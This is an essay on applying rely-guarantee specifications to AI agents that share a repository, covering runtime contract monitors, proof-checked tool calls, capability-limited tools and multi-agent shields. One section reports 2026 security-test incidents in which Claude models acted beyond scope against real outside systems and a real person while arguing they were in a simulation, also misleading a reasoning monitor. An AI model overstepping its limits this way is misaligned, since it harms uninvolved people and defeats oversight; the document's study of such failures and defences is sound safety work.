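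Koomullil's one-sentence outline of the parallel case requires each branch's rely to follow from the conjunction of the other branches' guarantees. With two branches, this agrees with the parallel rule. With three, a literal reading is too lenient, because each step has to satisfy only the guarantee of the actor that takes it. The rely therefore has to follow from each of the other branches' guarantees separately. Suppose the developer promises never to change `charge`. No change that removes `charge(amount)` satisfies both the developer's guarantee and agent A's, so B's rely follows from the two together and the check passes, even though A can still remove `charge(amount)`.

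Koomullil tested the checked part with a single GPT-5 agent in an isolated file system. The test software inserted 18 actions classed as unsafe into the agent's work, such as reading a password file, deleting someone else's files, or deleting more than the task's limit of five files. The Lean checks blocked 12, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. None of the six legitimate deletions and similar actions was blocked.

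None of the six unsafe actions that got through violated a clause. Five were deletions within the limit of five, so they may reflect how Koomullil classed the actions more than how well the checks worked. The sixth moved a recently changed file, which the check could not catch because that task had no clause about the age of moved files.

### Three hard cases

Suppose agent B discovers that the invoice must be a PDF and that no installed library can produce one. Installing a library changes the project's list of dependencies and its lockfile, which records the exact version of every package. B's guarantee, code' = code, forbids both changes. Installation also changes the set of packages that all tests on the machine use, and the specification has no variable for that set.

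A thread that needs more memory avoids this problem by allocating a new cell, which no other thread can own yet, so nobody else's proof is affected. The same is true of B's new invoice file. The lockfile, however, already exists, and everyone's code depends on it. *The Multi-Agent Coordination Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that when two agents add different dependencies, their lockfiles conflict every time. Such a conflict is at least visible, but if the installer silently upgrades a library that payments/ also uses, agent A's tests may fail for reasons A can't find in its own work.

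A guarantee compares the states before and after an action, using only the specification's variables. An action that changes only something outside those variables therefore counts as no change, and any guarantee that allows steps without effect allows it. B could delete another agent's directory in /tmp, occupy a network port that A's tests need, or use up the day's allowance of test payments without breaking any of its promises, because none of the five variables in its specification describes these things.

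In a proof about threads, "everything else stays the same" has an exact meaning because the heap contains every cell that the program can reach. Agents have no such list. When a person asks an agent not to disturb anyone, nobody has written down everything the request covers, and the person will think of some of it only after the agent has caused damage.

An edit can satisfy every clause of R_B and still change what a call means. Suppose the developer edits one line so that `charge` takes its amount in cents instead of euros. The call `charge(amount)` still works, so `forms` is unchanged, but the next invoice for 50 euros charges the customer 50 cents. Reformatting the entire repository, by contrast, could change thousands of lines without harming anyone.

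We can put some of this meaning into the specification. In place of the call forms, the rely can preserve statements about what a call does, such as this triple, with balances in euros:

```
{balance = b}  charge(x)  {balance = b - x}
```

B would rely on every such triple that holds before a change still holding after it. The developer's edit makes this triple false, so the rely now excludes the edit. This represents the change of meaning as a change to a named fact, but someone has to write the triple, and checking it takes a proof or at least a test after each edit. Other meanings are harder to write down. For example, no one has a formula to rule out an email that accompanies the invoice and has the right total but threatens a loyal customer with legal action.

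### Three ways to cover what nobody wrote down

The three answers below work differently in each of the hard cases.

| | The unlisted package | State with no name | A change of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default promise to change nothing unnamed | Stops B until someone extends its task | Protects what the system can block | No effect |
| Extending the specification on request | Works if someone can answer | Works if the agent notices | Works if the agent notices |
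| A clause that the model interprets | The agent decides alone | Some protection, with mistakes | Some protection, with mistakes |

A default promise not to change anything the task doesn't name resembles the frame rule, under which every unmentioned cell stays unchanged. The agent's runtime can partly enforce this promise. By default, OpenAI's Codex has no network access and can write only inside the workspace, where a few folders are also read-only. Without network access, B's installation fails, so B discovers the gap in its specification before changing anything.

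Such a sandbox is much coarser than B's guarantee, since it lets B edit payments/. Making it finer has a drawback, because agents are poor at predicting which part of a file they will edit, as Nikolaev's test showed. Nobody can keep the promise literally, either. Python saves compiled copies of imported code beside the source files, so running the tests can break code' = code. In practice, the default needs a list of exceptions, and whoever writes it must again think of every case.

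The second answer lets the specification grow during the task. When B asks to add one named library, the request adds actions to G_B. Earlier checks still hold, so only the new actions need comparing with every other actor's rely. If A's rely includes "the installed packages don't change while my tests run", B's installation has to wait for those tests, and a program could work that out without asking anyone.

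Codex sends such requests to a person, who sees the command B has asked to run but usually has no written rely for A to compare it with. If no person is available, the action fails and the agent that started the task gets the error, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. OpenAI also describes how GPT-6 Astra can ask a question in Codex and, while waiting, continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

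OpenAI now encourages developers to have its models ask less often. *Using GPT-6* includes a suggested prompt under which the model needs no permission for reversible tasks, and the GPT-6.2 guide reserves questions for cases such as large changes of scope and irreversible or destructive actions. But a reversible action can still interfere with other agents. B could install a library, find that it doesn't help, and remove it, but A's tests may have run in between. Undoing an action restores the state, but a rely condition has to hold at every step because other actors can act on what they see there. Before changing shared state, an agent would need to consider whether anyone could notice the change before it is undone.

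The agent must also recognise that it has left its footprint before it can ask. The sandbox triggers the question when the agent opens a network connection, but not when an edit inside the workspace changes an amount from euros to cents.

The third answer is to write clauses in ordinary language and let the model apply them. The newer Codex prompt on Diffchecker includes an instruction to keep edits within the "ownership boundaries" implied by the request and the surrounding code. No program can evaluate this phrase, but a model may infer from it that a directory in /tmp belongs to someone else, or that changing the unit of an amount will harm callers. CoAgent depends on the same ability, and its agents sometimes misjudged whether a change mattered.

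The judgement also varies with the wording. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra may stop work early when its instruction files contain unclear or conflicting guidance. We also can't apply the parallel rule to a clause like "preserve what callers depend on", because its meaning isn't fixed until a model interprets it. Another model could read both agents' tasks in the morning and report possible conflicts. It would probably find this one, since both tasks mention `charge`, but it could miss others, so a report of no conflicts would not prove that there are none.

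Vague clauses are safer as promises than as assumptions. If A's task includes "leave alone anything that another person or agent may be using", A will sometimes misread the clause, but it protects things that otherwise had no protection. If B's task includes "the others will be careful", B may treat facts as stable that nobody has promised to preserve, and may skip a check it would otherwise have made. B's rely should therefore contain only clauses that someone can compare with A's guarantee, even if A's guarantee also makes vaguer promises.

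## When an assumption about others turns out false

The check of agent B's task against agent A's assumed that the developer's actions would satisfy both agents' rely conditions. In the following run, they don't. R_B and G_B are agent B's rely and guarantee conditions.

| Step | Actor | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | writes `billing/invoice.py` | in G_B |
| 2 | Developer | edits a date-formatting function | in R_B |
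| 3 | B | takes the lock on the table of charges | in G_B |
| 4 | B | enters three sample charges | in G_B |
| 5 | Developer | opens the database by hand and empties the table | outside R_B |
| 6 | B | deletes the folder payments/ | outside G_B |

Agent B has met its specification. G_B binds B only as long as every change by others is in R_B, and the change at step 5 was not. From then on, the specification allows B to do anything, including deleting payments/ or finishing the invoice. A caller can check a precondition once, before the program starts, but others can break a rely condition at any moment while B is working.

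### One step longer

Let E mean that every change by others is in the rely, and M that every step of the agent is in the guarantee. The obvious specification is "E implies M", judged over the whole run, which Abadi and Lamport used in *Composing Specifications*. They later replaced it with a stricter one that differs in a single case.

| What happens in the run | "E implies M" | The stricter condition |
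|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks anything | met | met |
| Only the agent breaks its guarantee | not met | not met |
| The agent breaks its guarantee, and later someone breaks the rely | met | not met |
| Someone breaks the rely, and later the agent breaks its guarantee | met | met |

In the third row, agent B might delete payments/ at 10:02 and the developer might empty the table at 10:05. The assumption E is then false over the whole run, so "E implies M" is true even though agent B broke the guarantee M before the developer broke E. Lamport has since remarked that no correct implementation could allow such behaviour. Agent B would need to know at 10:02 what the developer was going to do at 10:05.

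*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives the stricter condition that the guarantee M must remain true at least one step longer than the assumption E. For every n, if the first n states of a run don't violate E, the first n + 1 states must not violate M. Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy used the same idea in 1981 for processes that communicate by messages. If a process's assumption has held for every message so far, its guarantee must still hold after the next one.

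The extra step prevents both sides from failing at the same time, which would let each blame the other. The proof of the parallel rule already depended on this step.

Jones's specifications already meet the condition if unfinished runs count as runs. The condition determines who may break a promise first, but it doesn't change the fourth row of the table, which is where step 6 belongs.

### Why this matters more for agents

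For threads, the fourth row is usually harmless, because the parallel rule ensures that no run of a verified program contains a breach. Agent B has no such guarantee, because it works with people and services whose behavior nobody has proved anything about.

Abadi and Lamport's *Open Systems in TLA* (1994) points out that no system behaves as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment. B can't deliver a working invoice if someone keeps deleting the file, for example. But B can still leave payments/ alone, because nothing the developer does can force B to delete it. The usual specification makes both the result and the restraint depend on the same assumption, although only the result needs it.

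A thread's code also limits what can happen after a breach. In the array search, a breach by the odd thread could at worst make the program return a wrong position, because the even thread has no command that could do more harm. Programs that compute memory addresses are less safe, because a write to a corrupted address can land almost anywhere in the program's memory. An agent composes its commands as it works, so after a breach it might do anything its permissions allow, such as emailing customers or making payments.

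Perhaps whoever broke the assumption should bear some of the consequences, as in commercial contracts, where a supplier need not deliver to a customer who doesn't pay. But the unpaid supplier still may not destroy the customer's property. And if B deletes payments/, the harm also falls on agent A and the company's customers, who didn't break the assumption.

An agent can respond to a breach that nobody expected, while a thread reacts only if its programmer foresaw the breach and wrote a test for it. For example, an agent that finds its three sample charges missing can work out that someone has changed the table and ask a person what to do.

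### Promises with and without conditions

Agent B's specification could use this ability, and it could separate the promises that need R_B from those that don't:

```
Whatever others do
  U_B:  B sends write commands only for its two files, for rows
        of the table that it entered itself, and for the lock

As long as every change by others is in R_B
  G_B and Q_B, as before

Once B has noticed a change outside R_B
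  S_B:  B removes its own rows from the table
        B releases the lock if the table is then empty
        B reports the change, asks what to do, and does nothing else
```

U_B is an ordinary guarantee paired with the loosest possible rely, which allows every change. It is a promise about the commands B sends, which B controls, and the state needs an auxiliary variable to record them. B can't unconditionally promise the old clause code' = code, which requires it to leave all other files unchanged, because the effects of its commands depend partly on what others do. If someone replaced `billing/invoice.py` with a link to `payments/charge.py`, B's next write to its own file would change the payment code.

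Other promises in G_B can't become unconditional either. For example, B promises to leave the table empty whenever it releases the lock. If the developer inserts a fourth row while B holds the lock, and B deletes only its own three rows before releasing it, the table won't be empty. To keep the promise regardless of what others do, B would have to delete a row that may matter to someone.

S_B covers more than stopping because an agent that stops while holding the lock blocks agent A's tests. In this run the developer has already emptied the table, so B can release the lock and report. With the extra row, B would keep the lock and ask, and A would have to wait for the answer.

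B also responds only when it notices the breach, so from the breach until then, U_B is the only promise still in force. If B's rely excludes harmless edits, B stops too often, which may be why OpenAI loosened Codex's instruction to stop on unexpected changes. But continuing isn't safe either, since agents in the SWE-Touch tests often failed when a user's edit made their premises false.

### A gate that sticks

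Engineers who write control software have long had to make assumptions about its environment without any guarantee that they hold. *Determining the Specification of a Control System from That of Its Environment* (Hayes, Jackson and Jones, 2003) derives a program's specification from such assumptions. Its example is a sluice gate that lets water onto a field. A motor moves the gate up and down, and sensors detect when it is fully open or closed.

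The farmer's requirement concerns the gate, which should be open for a certain share of the time. The program has no direct access to the gate and can only switch the motor and read the sensors. One could specify the program in those terms, for example "run the motor upwards until the top sensor comes on", but it would be hard to tell from this whether the field gets its water. Hayes, Jackson and Jones begin with the requirement on the gate and write down what they assume about the equipment. They then derive what the program must do. With invented numbers, this looks as follows:

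```
Requirement:  the gate is fully open for about 10 minutes in every 3 hours

Assumptions:  the top sensor is on exactly when the gate is fully open
              the bottom sensor is on exactly when it is fully closed
              a running motor moves the gate from end to end within 1 minute

Program:      switches the motor so that the requirement holds
              whenever the assumptions do
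```

The assumptions serve as a rely condition. The last one covers a whole minute, so such conditions describe stretches of time instead of single steps.

Now a log jams the gate halfway up. The last assumption is false, and a program waiting for the top sensor may run the motor until it burns out. Jones, Hayes and Jackson took up such failures in a follow-up report in 2007, which discusses how to separate the detection and management of faults from normal operation. The method can do this by adding weaker assumptions, each paired with a weaker promise. For the gate, the layers could be these:

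| If | then the program promises |
|---|---|
| the sensors are right, the motor obeys its switch, and the gate moves freely | to keep the irrigation schedule |
| the sensors are right and the motor obeys its switch | to raise an alarm within a minute if the gate sticks |
| the motor obeys its switch | never to run the motor for more than a minute at a time |

Each assumption is weaker than the one above it, and a program that meets the whole table must keep every promise whose assumption still holds. When all goes well, it must keep all three. If the log jams the gate, the program no longer has to meet the schedule, but it must still keep the other two promises. If a sensor fails as well, it must still protect the motor. The last assumption can also fail, for instance if the switch sticks, and then no program can protect the motor, so it needs a fuse. *Deriving specifications of control programs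 for cyber physical systems*, by Burns, Hayes and Jones, later extended this work into a framework for systems that must stay safe even though their physical parts may fail.

Agent B's task could have a middle layer of the same kind, between R_B and no assumption. Suppose others may withdraw `charge(amount)` or tamper with the table, but still leave B's two files alone. B can then no longer promise a working invoice, but it can promise to report success only if the invoice's tests have passed since the last such change it noticed, and to leave its files in place for whoever continues the work. With this layer, the company wouldn't lose a morning's work every time someone breaks one clause of the rely.

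### A monitor that separates the two kinds of failure

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) present ContrAgent, a system that checks assumptions and guarantees while an agent is running. It sits between the agent and its tools and compares each tool call with a library of contracts. A contract's assumption concerns things that the agent's environment decides, such as tool results, user messages, permissions and the actions of other agents. Its guarantee may also concern the agent's own calls. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. The checking uses no language model, only simple tests such as whether the agent called the refund tool and whether the amount is at most 42 dollars.

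At each moment a contract has one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| IDLE | The assumption has failed, and nothing that happens later can make it true again |
| FAIL | The guarantee has failed in the same final way, and the assumption has not |
| ACTIVE | Neither has finally failed, though the agent may still owe something |

If a contract requires a confirmation after each refund, the verdict stays ACTIVE after a refund because the confirmation may still come. If the session ends without one, the verdict becomes FAIL. The verdict for agent B's run is IDLE after step 5, when the contract no longer requires anything of the agent.

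During a session, ContrAgent rejects any event that would permanently break an assumption or a guarantee. If the event is a tool call, then depending on the contract, ContrAgent blocks it, replaces it with a safe alternative or asks a person, and the agent receives a short explanation. If the event is an incoming message or a tool result that breaks an assumption, ContrAgent can withhold it from the agent.

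Withholding a tool result makes sense when the text itself is dangerous, as with an email that contains an attacker's instructions. It is the wrong response to a change in shared state. If a search shows that `charge(amount)` is gone, hiding the result doesn't bring the function back, and agent B loses the information it needs to stop and ask. Xiao and colleagues note that withholding a result doesn't undo what the tool did. Agents that share a repository should be told when an assumption about its state is broken and how they are supposed to respond.

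ContrAgent can also review the record of a finished session, where the same problem arises because the final verdict depends on whether "assumption implies guarantee" holds for the whole record. Suppose an agent refunds 50 dollars against a limit of 42, and the policy service returns invalid data an hour later. The final verdict is IDLE, so the later failure hides the earlier violation. Xiao and colleagues prove that the final verdict agrees with the live ones for guarantees that a finite run can violate, but only if the assumption held to the end. The remedy is easy to express in temporal logic, which they use to write their contracts. Jonsson and Tsay, in *Assumption/Guarantee Specifications in Linear-Time Temporal Logic*, showed that operators referring to the past allow a short formula for such specifications. This formula requires that, at every moment, if the assumption held at all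 earlier moments, the guarantee has held up to and including that moment. A reviewer of ContrAgent's records could get much the same effect by keeping the first verdict of FAIL or IDLE.

In live tests, ContrAgent held agents to their guarantees with little loss of useful work. Xiao and colleagues ran gemini-2.5-flash on 40 tasks in each of seven customer-service domains. The written procedure permitted some tasks and forbade others.

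| | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the instructions | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the procedure in the instructions stopped only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. The evidence supports only half of the design, because none of the paper's four benchmarks tests what happens when an assumption fails. The contracts also cover one agent at a time. Xiao and colleagues leave combining several agents' contracts, as the parallel rule does, to future work.

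### Told that nothing was real

In security tests in 2026, several AI models acted on a false assumption about their surroundings and reached real systems. In September, Anthropic reported four such incidents, involving seven test runs of its Claude models. In each run, the model had to obtain a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The testers told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems.

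The test's safety depended on the false assumption that nothing within reach was real. If that had been true, no action in the exercise could have harmed an outsider. The instructions contained no promise that would still protect outsiders if the assumption failed, and they didn't even name the systems that belonged to the exercise.

The models had plenty of evidence that the assumption was false, and responded to it differently. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the evidence and reran the model from various points in the record, clearer signs of a real network made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. When the model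 realised its mistake, it stopped at once, though in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic calls the pattern biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Its first report, in July, had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. Anthropic now thinks it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from what they wrote.

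The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July 2026, under different circumstances. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately enabled internet access. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious one, it acted against the maintainer of a software project, a real person with no connection to the test, and wrote that this person was simulated, a false assumption the model had supplied itself.

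In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether correcting the assumption would have stopped the attack. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue with simulated tools, so nothing could reach the real internet.

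With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16, it continued the attack in every run observed. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The corrections changed the model's answers but not its behaviour, while an explicit prohibition stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. This favours promises that don't depend on the assumption. An instruction to attack only the machines on a given list applies whether the other machines are real or simulated, so a model gains nothing by deciding they are simulated. The evidence is limited because the researchers tested the prohibition only on top of all 16 corrections, not alone. Three failures in 25 would also be far too many for an action that harms strangers.

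Stating a scope does not by itself keep an agent within it either. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises, each with a specified target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did, and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. The newer Claude models behaved much better, but they also recognised more often that their conduct was being tested, so the researchers can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary work.

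The incidents also show a risk in relying on S_B, the instruction to stop once B has noticed a breach, because the agent deciding whether a breach has occurred also wants to finish the task. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked the models whether the maintainer was real, they looked for 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue.

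Someone other than the agent should therefore judge whether an assumption has failed, using the evidence without the agent's account of it. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the incident, without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely than the original to recognise signs of a real system. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that the surroundings were simulated.

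Both organisations also rely on barriers outside the model for promises that must hold whatever happens. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls for test environments that prevent harm by models "regardless of whether they behave as expected". Anthropic believes its own incidents wouldn't have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. Like the fuse on the sluice gate's motor, a disconnected network protects outsiders even when every assumption in the software is false.

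## Showing that promises are kept

Agent B's specification now contains some promises that hold whatever other agents do and some that depend on R_B. Nobody has shown that B will keep any of them, and the parallel rule can't show this because it only combines finished proofs. Comparing the two agents' tasks doesn't show that A follows its instructions either, since the result would have been the same if A ignored them.

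A programmer can prove a thread's guarantee from its code. The even thread of the array search has only one command that writes to shared memory, x := i, and the thread reaches it only when i is below x and A[i] is a match. Every write in every possible run therefore lowers x to a matching position, as the guarantee requires.

An agent has no such code, and nobody can work out its tool calls from the billions of numbers in its model. Neither the developer nor the company that processes the card payments has promised anything either, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else.

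| Actor | What someone could check | Who could supply the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Thread | its code | its programmer |
| Agent | the tools through which it acts | whoever builds the tools, or the agent itself, one call at a time |
| Person | the access rights of their account | whoever administers the repository or database |
| Outside service | its published interface and its past responses | the company that runs it |

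For the agent and the developer, the check concerns what they can reach instead of how they decide.

### Code that nobody has read

Separation logic can already handle unknown code. A web page may run scripts from several companies, and its author can't inspect them all and has to assume that one of them is hostile. *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, 2017) presents a logic for such programs, built on top of Iris. The logic relies on a programming language in which code can't make up the address of a memory cell, and can use a cell or a function only if other code has handed it a reference, which security researchers call a capability.

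Suppose a module owns a cell at x that must always contain an even number. The module keeps the address private and hands out one function, add2, which adds 2 to the cell in one indivisible step. The resource invariant J is "x ↦ n for some even number n". The proof shows that add2 preserves J and that the module gives other code no other way to reach the cell. It assumes nothing about that code, so J stays true even if unknown code calls add2 many times from several threads or crashes partway through. Researchers call this property robust safety. If the module handed out the address, unknown code could store 7 there, so the proof would fail at the line that hands it out.

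Swasey and colleagues also verify a pattern called the caretaker, a wrapper that passes requests on to an object until the wrapper's owner switches it off. Agent B could have access to the table of charges through a caretaker that is switched off when B's task ends.

If we treat an agent as unknown code whose capabilities are its tools, its promise becomes a property of those tools. A save command that rejects writes to B's two files ensures that A keeps its promise inv' = inv, whatever A tries. A database tool that always takes the lock, and releases it only when the table is empty, does the same for the promises about the table.

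This works only if every route to the shared state goes through such a tool, but most coding agents have a command line that can do anything the user's account can do. Each tool must keep the promise for every input, whatever the order and timing of the calls. The agent must also be unable to make up a capability, which is harder to ensure than in a programming language because a password is just text. For example, an agent could find the database password in a configuration file and so gain a capability that nobody gave it.

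The same restrictions can apply to people. If the database had refused every connection that bypassed the lock, the developer couldn't have emptied the table by hand while B was using it. But someone can always change the access rights, so the promise depends on the administrator.

Other promises are harder to build into a tool. To protect `charge(amount)`, the save command would have to check before each save whether the call would still behave the same way.

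### A proof with every tool call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) replaces fixed rules with a proof that the agent supplies for each tool call. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The contract allows commitments of at most 2,000 euros, lets the passport go only to the consulate, and excludes hotels with a recorded rating below 7. The agent runs in a sandbox and can act on the outside world only through a program called the Airlock. With every call, the agent must send a proof in Lean that the contract will hold throughout the call. The Airlock writes the statement to be proved and carries out the call only if the proof is correct.

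In a sample session, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating on record, so the statement is false and no proof of it exists. The agent requests a rating and gets 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded 5. Later an email tells it to send the passport to another address, and that call fails in the same way. Both calls fail without the Airlock having to detect the commission or the trick in the email.

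To form the statement, the Airlock uses a model of each tool, which lists every state that can arise during the call, including through changes by others:

```
for every state s that satisfies the contract
and matches what the agent saw:
    the model covers a call that starts in s, and
    every state the model allows during the call
    satisfies the contract
```

The changes that the model allows others to make act as a rely condition, and the contract acts as a guarantee by limiting what the call may do. By induction over the calls, the contract holds throughout the run. A thread's programmer proves all the steps in advance, but here the agent writes a separate proof for each step once it knows what the step is, so nobody has to predict what the agent will do.

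Writing a proof takes time, and the world may change meanwhile. Between calls, the Airlock regularly performs a control step, in which it may wait, correct something or end the contract. The agent chooses a number n, and its proof must show that the call will still be safe after up to n such steps. This is a limited kind of stability. If more than n steps pass, the agent has to submit a new request with a new proof.

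The models could fail if the agent could act outside the calls that the Airlock runs. For example, if it could delete emails directly while a tool was reading the mailbox, a correct model of the tool would have to include whatever that particular agent might do. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore assume isolation, meaning that the agent affects the system only through those calls and gives a running tool nothing beyond its initial input.

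Under this assumption they prove that anything that can happen during a call with the agent present can also happen with the agent absent. The proof tracks the outside world, the recorded state and the tool's internal state through time. The agent changes none of them directly, and how they develop doesn't depend on it, so the same course of events is possible without it. This gives the Airlock a form of robust safety, because a tool's builder can examine the tool once, with no agent running, and the result applies to every agent, including a hostile one.

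### What remains assumed

The proof that the contract protects the outside world still depends on seven assumptions.

| Assumption | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only true statements | A bug in the checker |
| The models cover everything that can happen during a call | A price moves faster than the model allows |
| The contract starts in a permitted state, and the control steps keep it there | An error in the routine that starts the contract |
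| The Airlock runs as designed | Someone swaps a call's input after the check |
| The records match the world | A hotel cancels a room that the records list as held |
| The clauses express what the parties want | The flight and the hotel are for different dates |
| The agent has no other way to act | The sandbox leaves a network connection open |

Several of these conditions concern outside services, which have made no promise to meet them, and none concerns the agent's intentions. The payment service must respect the limit on each charge, and the hotel must honour its confirmations. Ciliberto and colleagues propose that the parties record who answers for each such condition and what evidence supports it, or agree to accept the risk. This gives someone a reason to keep the condition and a way to settle the loss if it fails, but it doesn't prove that the service will meet it.

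Rely-guarantee reasoning also applies between tools. Suppose one team has verified a payment tool and another a booking tool. Their proofs can be combined if running either tool causes only changes that the idle tool's proof allows, a condition Ciliberto and colleagues trace to Jones. For instance, a merchant may charge an earlier payment during a booking call, so the payment tool's proof has to allow for charges that arrive while that tool is idle.

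The guarantee covers safety but not progress, so an agent that can't find a proof can't act. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how often agents find the proofs in time or how much computation the search takes. They also cover only one agent under one contract, and leave agents that share resources to a second paper. If agents A and B each worked behind an Airlock, A's calls would count as outside changes in the models of B's tools. Someone would still have to write down which changes A may make.

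### One checkpoint for all changes

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a system of several agents in which none can change the shared state directly. Each agent receives only the part of the state that its role needs. It can send a proposed change to a central program, the meta-agent, which has the whole state. The meta-agent checks the proposal against a fixed list of invariants, accepts or refuses it, and records the decision in a log that nobody can rewrite.

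In Sterling's example, two agents share a budget of $100,000. Agent A proposes to spend $45,000 and agent B $60,000. Either purchase is allowed alone, but together they come to $105,000. If both agents check the budget before either spends, both go ahead, which is the write skew described earlier. The meta-agent accepts one proposal and refuses the other. Sterling proves that the invariants hold even if proposals come from errors or from an attacker's instructions. A person with authority over the system can still approve a change that breaks an invariant.

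Sterling defines the roles from an expert's formal description of a field such as medical billing. A language model lists what each process reads and writes, groups processes whose lists largely overlap, and gives each group to one role. A final check removes access that no process in the role needs. This limits the harm a faulty agent can do, and works best where people know the processes in advance. But Agent A has to find every call to `charge`, so its slice would be nearly the whole repository.

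Each of Sterling's invariants describes a single state, but the meta-agent has both the current and the proposed state, so it could check a guarantee condition the same way.

### What a promise adds to enforcement

When every change passes through one checkpoint that checks it against the whole state and refuses anything forbidden, safety doesn't depend on promises. The agents in Sterling's example promise nothing, and the budget is still safe. But promises can protect the agents' work, which the checkpoint doesn't. Agent B might spend an hour negotiating its $60,000 purchase and then have it refused because A has just spent $45,000. If A had promised to spend at most $40,000, and its tools enforced that limit, B could have relied on the money from the start.

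Without a central checkpoint, what each agent's tools should permit depends on what the other agents have promised. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) show this in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with two agents that each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1, and the best is agent 1 choosing 1 and agent 2 choosing 0. A shield is a filter that removes unsafe choices before an agent can make them.

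| Shield | Agent 1 may choose | Agent 2 may choose | Best outcome possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shield that controls both choices | 0 or 1, but not 1 together with agent 2 | 0 or 1, but not 1 together with agent 1 | yes |
| Separate shields, no promises | 0 | 0 | no |
| Separate shields, agent 2 promises always to choose 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | yes |

In the second row, each shield must forbid 1 because the other agent might choose 1. In the last row, agent 2's shield enforces its promise, so agent 1 can rely on that promise and use a looser shield.

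Adalat and colleagues apply this to reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and reward. The agents' learned behaviour can be as opaque as a language model's, so the proof is about the shields.

1. Propose one promise for each agent, and check that all the promises together imply the team's safety rule.
2. List every possible situation, including a record of whether each promise has been broken.
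3. Remove the situations in which a promise has been broken. Also remove any situation where no set of separate shields works. A set works if it leaves each agent at least one choice and if every combination of permitted choices leads only to situations still on the list.
4. Repeat step 3 until the list stops shrinking.
5. If the starting situation is still on the list, accept the promises and use the shields found in step 3.

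The final list is called a fixed point because another pass would not change it. Each agent's shield may rely on the others' promises because step 3 checks all the shields together. As in the induction behind the parallel rule, the agents start in a safe situation, and no permitted step leads from a safe situation to an unsafe one.

In one test, two agents stand on pressure plates that hold doors open while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without promises, either holder might step off its plate, so the runner's shield has to keep the runner away from the doors. If the holders promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, it can cross.

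Adalat and colleagues tested six simulated environments, with three training runs for each setting. In three of the environments, no separate shields could enforce the full safety rule without promises. In the other three, adding promises raised the agents' rewards close to the rewards of a centrally controlled team. The search for promises can be large. For a line of cars that had to keep safe distances, the program examined 12,001 sets of promises and certified 22.

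The method requires a finite model that covers every possible situation and everything that can follow from it. Nobody has such a model of a code repository where people and agents work. Someone planning the agents' tasks could still follow the same order, choosing the promises together and checking them as a set before building any restrictions into the tools.

### Teams whose members can be replaced

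*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) uses contracts to decide which agent should do which part of a team's task. A contract covers one or more steps of the task. For each step, it gives a time limit, a required probability of success and a rule for choosing the next step. Any agent that meets the contract can take over the work without changes to the other agents' contracts.

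The main example is a maze in which a knight, a rook and a king, each moving as in chess, press plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. The program assigns the steps, trains the agents, measures how often each succeeds, and then adjusts the assignments and required probabilities. After 940,000 training steps, the king succeeded at its first plate 1% of the time and reached the throne 55% of the time. The program switched to another route and gave several steps to different pieces. After 2.75 million training steps, the six steps of the new route had estimated success rates between 98% and 100%.

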